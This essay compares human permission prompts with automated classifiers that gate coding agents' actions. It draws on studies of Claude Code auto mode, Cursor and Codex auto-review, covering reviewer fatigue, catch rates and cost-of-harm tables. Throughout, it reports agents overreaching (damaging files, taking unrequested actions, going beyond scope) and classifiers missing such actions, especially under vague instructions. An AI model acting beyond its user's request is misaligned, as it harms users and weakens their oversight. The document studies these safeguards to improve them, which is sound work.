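Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that measured $k$. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one routine permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead, which never ran. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier blocked 937 of them (89%).

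The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the example above, a prompt would be worth 6 seconds at first and less than 2 seconds later. The drop is consistent with models of reviewer fatigue, though testers who got through that many prompts may also have clicked faster from the start.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The high approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless, because most prompts are for harmless commands. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so these figures don't measure how often people catch dangerous actions. They do suggest that people think more about plans than about commands. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent would do, and the user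 knows better than any classifier whether that is what she wants. There can be dozens of commands to approve, and she may have to read a whole script to know what one of them does.

Developers' accounts fit this explanation. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had requested (51%). Only 34% intervened because the agent was about to run a risky command. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

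A system should therefore ask people about goals, approaches, scope and the few actions with serious consequences, but not about every routine command. It should also be careful about what it learns from their answers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. A refusal is ambiguous too, since the user may be objecting to one command or to the whole approach.

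### A classifier in front of the person

Tired users also switch the prompts off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, automatic approval contributed to the damage, and in 31, users approved prompts that didn't show what the command would do to their files.

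*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, describes a deferral policy with several stages that replaces most approval prompts. Actions that only read information pass without review, as do edits to files inside the project, which version control can usually undo. A language model classifier reviews the rest, starting with a quick, deliberately suspicious check and reasoning at more length about anything it flags. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code turns to a person. If no user is present, the process ends, which is safe as long as a half-finished task does no harm.

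According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive sessions on current versions start in auto mode on every plan. The mode also discourages Claude from stopping to ask clarifying questions, so users see fewer approval prompts and learn less often when the agent is uncertain.

In the March tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Asking the user would have settled that question immediately.

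The limits of three and 20 blocks don't help with such misses, because they count only blocked actions. They are useful when the agent is stuck, including when the classifier blocks it by mistake. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, 20 mistaken blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions, so an agent that reaches the limit sooner has probably met a real conflict.

The next table applies the deferral rule to these rates, again with one harmful action in 1,000 and ten hours of damage. The assumed times are 5 seconds for a quick approval, a minute for a careful one, and a minute's delay to the agent for a false alarm. The careful reviewer's 95% catch rate is also an assumption.

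| Who checks each action | Time spent per action | Expected harm per action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 s | 36 s | 36 s |
| A person who stops 13.6% of harmful actions | 5 s | 31.1 s | 36.1 s |
| A classifier that stops 83% | 0.2 s | 6.1 s | 6.4 s |
| A careful person who stops 95% | 60 s | 1.8 s | 61.8 s |

On these assumptions, quick approval does no better than no check. Careful review prevents the most harm but takes far too much time for routine actions.

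Requiring both a classifier and a person to approve each action adds little if the person is inattentive. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only 6 of the 116 it allowed. Requiring both to approve would therefore have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Letting the testers overrule the classifier would have been much worse. They approved 800 of the 937 commands it blocked, so if they had decided the same way after a warning, only 137 of the 1,053 would have been stopped. This is a good reason to send a block back to the agent first instead of asking a person to approve the command.

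### Cursor and OpenAI

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, has a similar system. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Some enterprise customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. Cursor's classifier can open files in the project before it decides, whereas the March version of Anthropic's received only the user's messages and the agent's actions.

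These figures measure how often the system interrupts people, but not how many dangerous actions it catches. A classifier that allowed everything would never interrupt anyone. The 4% also isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, which counts only harmless actions.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that reviews actions by OpenAI's Codex agent in place of the user. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, 720 needed approval because they went beyond the sandbox, the restricted area where Codex can act freely. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After the denials, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask its user in three, whereas manual approval would have meant 720 interruptions. The reviewer also denied 90.3% of artificial test cases in which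 an agent went further than its user wanted, close to the 89% in Anthropic's experiment.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic was testing its own product and benefits if people let Claude work longer without interruption. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose. Being evaluated may have made them more careful, but they had less reason to worry about the consequences than an engineer with access to a live database.

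Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Using real sessions avoids the problem of artificial tasks, but users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Looking only at flagged sessions could also skew the comparison. If auto mode sessions were flagged more often for minor problems, serious harm would occur in a smaller share of the flagged auto mode sessions even if it was just as common overall.

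Independent experiments have found much higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions.

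| Experiment | Prompts per person | Bad actions among them | Bad actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Varied, mostly routine | 1 | 13.6% |
| Yan, asked about every action | 18 | 7 | 59.6% |
| Yan, asked when a model was unsure | 10 | 7 | 53.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 12 | 6 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequences shown | 12 | 6 | 75.8% |

The share of bad actions that people catch evidently varies between settings. In the independent studies, bad actions were common, sessions were short, and reviewing was the whole task. Real work is more like Anthropic's experiment in these ways, so 13.6% may be closer to the rate for someone clicking through prompts while coding. It would be a poor estimate for someone who gets two important requests a day.

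The third row, however, is discouraging for deferral. The model referred all 7 unrequested actions to a person, along with only 3 others, and people still approved 46% of the unrequested ones. Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, since one action was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome. Yan also let some participants set rules in advance. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the action came up, and this group stopped only about 40% of the unrequested actions.

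The classifier's catch rate also varies. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on requests that made the user's goal clear but left the scope or risk of the task unclear. The classifier missed 81% of the actions that went too far. The paper attributes the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the workload, not to an error in either figure. A company whose staff give vague instructions therefore shouldn't expect the classifier to stop 83% or 89% of harmful actions. When an instruction is unclear, it is better for the agent to ask what the user meant.

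### High-stakes changes

None of these experiments tested engineers carefully reviewing changes to systems they are responsible for. Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who already reviews every action carefully. In August, the company still recommended that users review Claude's actions themselves when Claude makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

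The deferral rule supports this advice. Suppose 1 in 50 such changes is harmful and each harmful change takes 100 hours to repair. The expected repair time is then two hours per change, and a classifier that misses 17% of harmful changes reduces it to about 20 minutes. A ten-minute review is worthwhile if the reviewer stops 95% of the remaining harmful changes, which saves 19 minutes per change, but not if the reviewer stops only 5%, which saves one minute.

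Many developers want an agent to do some work on its own and ask for approval on the rest. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% of the developers wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who runs several sessions in auto mode but switches back to manual approval for work that touches other teams. When Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he reads each review before it goes out.

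When a person does have to decide, she needs to know what the action will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, point out that the same command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. They tested auto mode with models from two other companies, one as the agent and one as the classifier. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks, compared with 19.7% for the same agent without any approval system. When they instead ran each command in an isolated environment and gave the automated approver a report of the command's effects, harm occurred in 10.0% of tasks.

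Similar information helps people reject unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues found that participants approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary prompt, and 32.5% when they also saw the exact action, the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps. When the same facts were arranged to show the action's overall consequence, they approved 24.2%, though the study was too small to establish that the arrangement itself helped. They also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 86% instead of 92%, and the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. The delay matters mainly when people review many prompts, since 17 extra seconds on each of 200 prompts a day adds up to nearly an hour.
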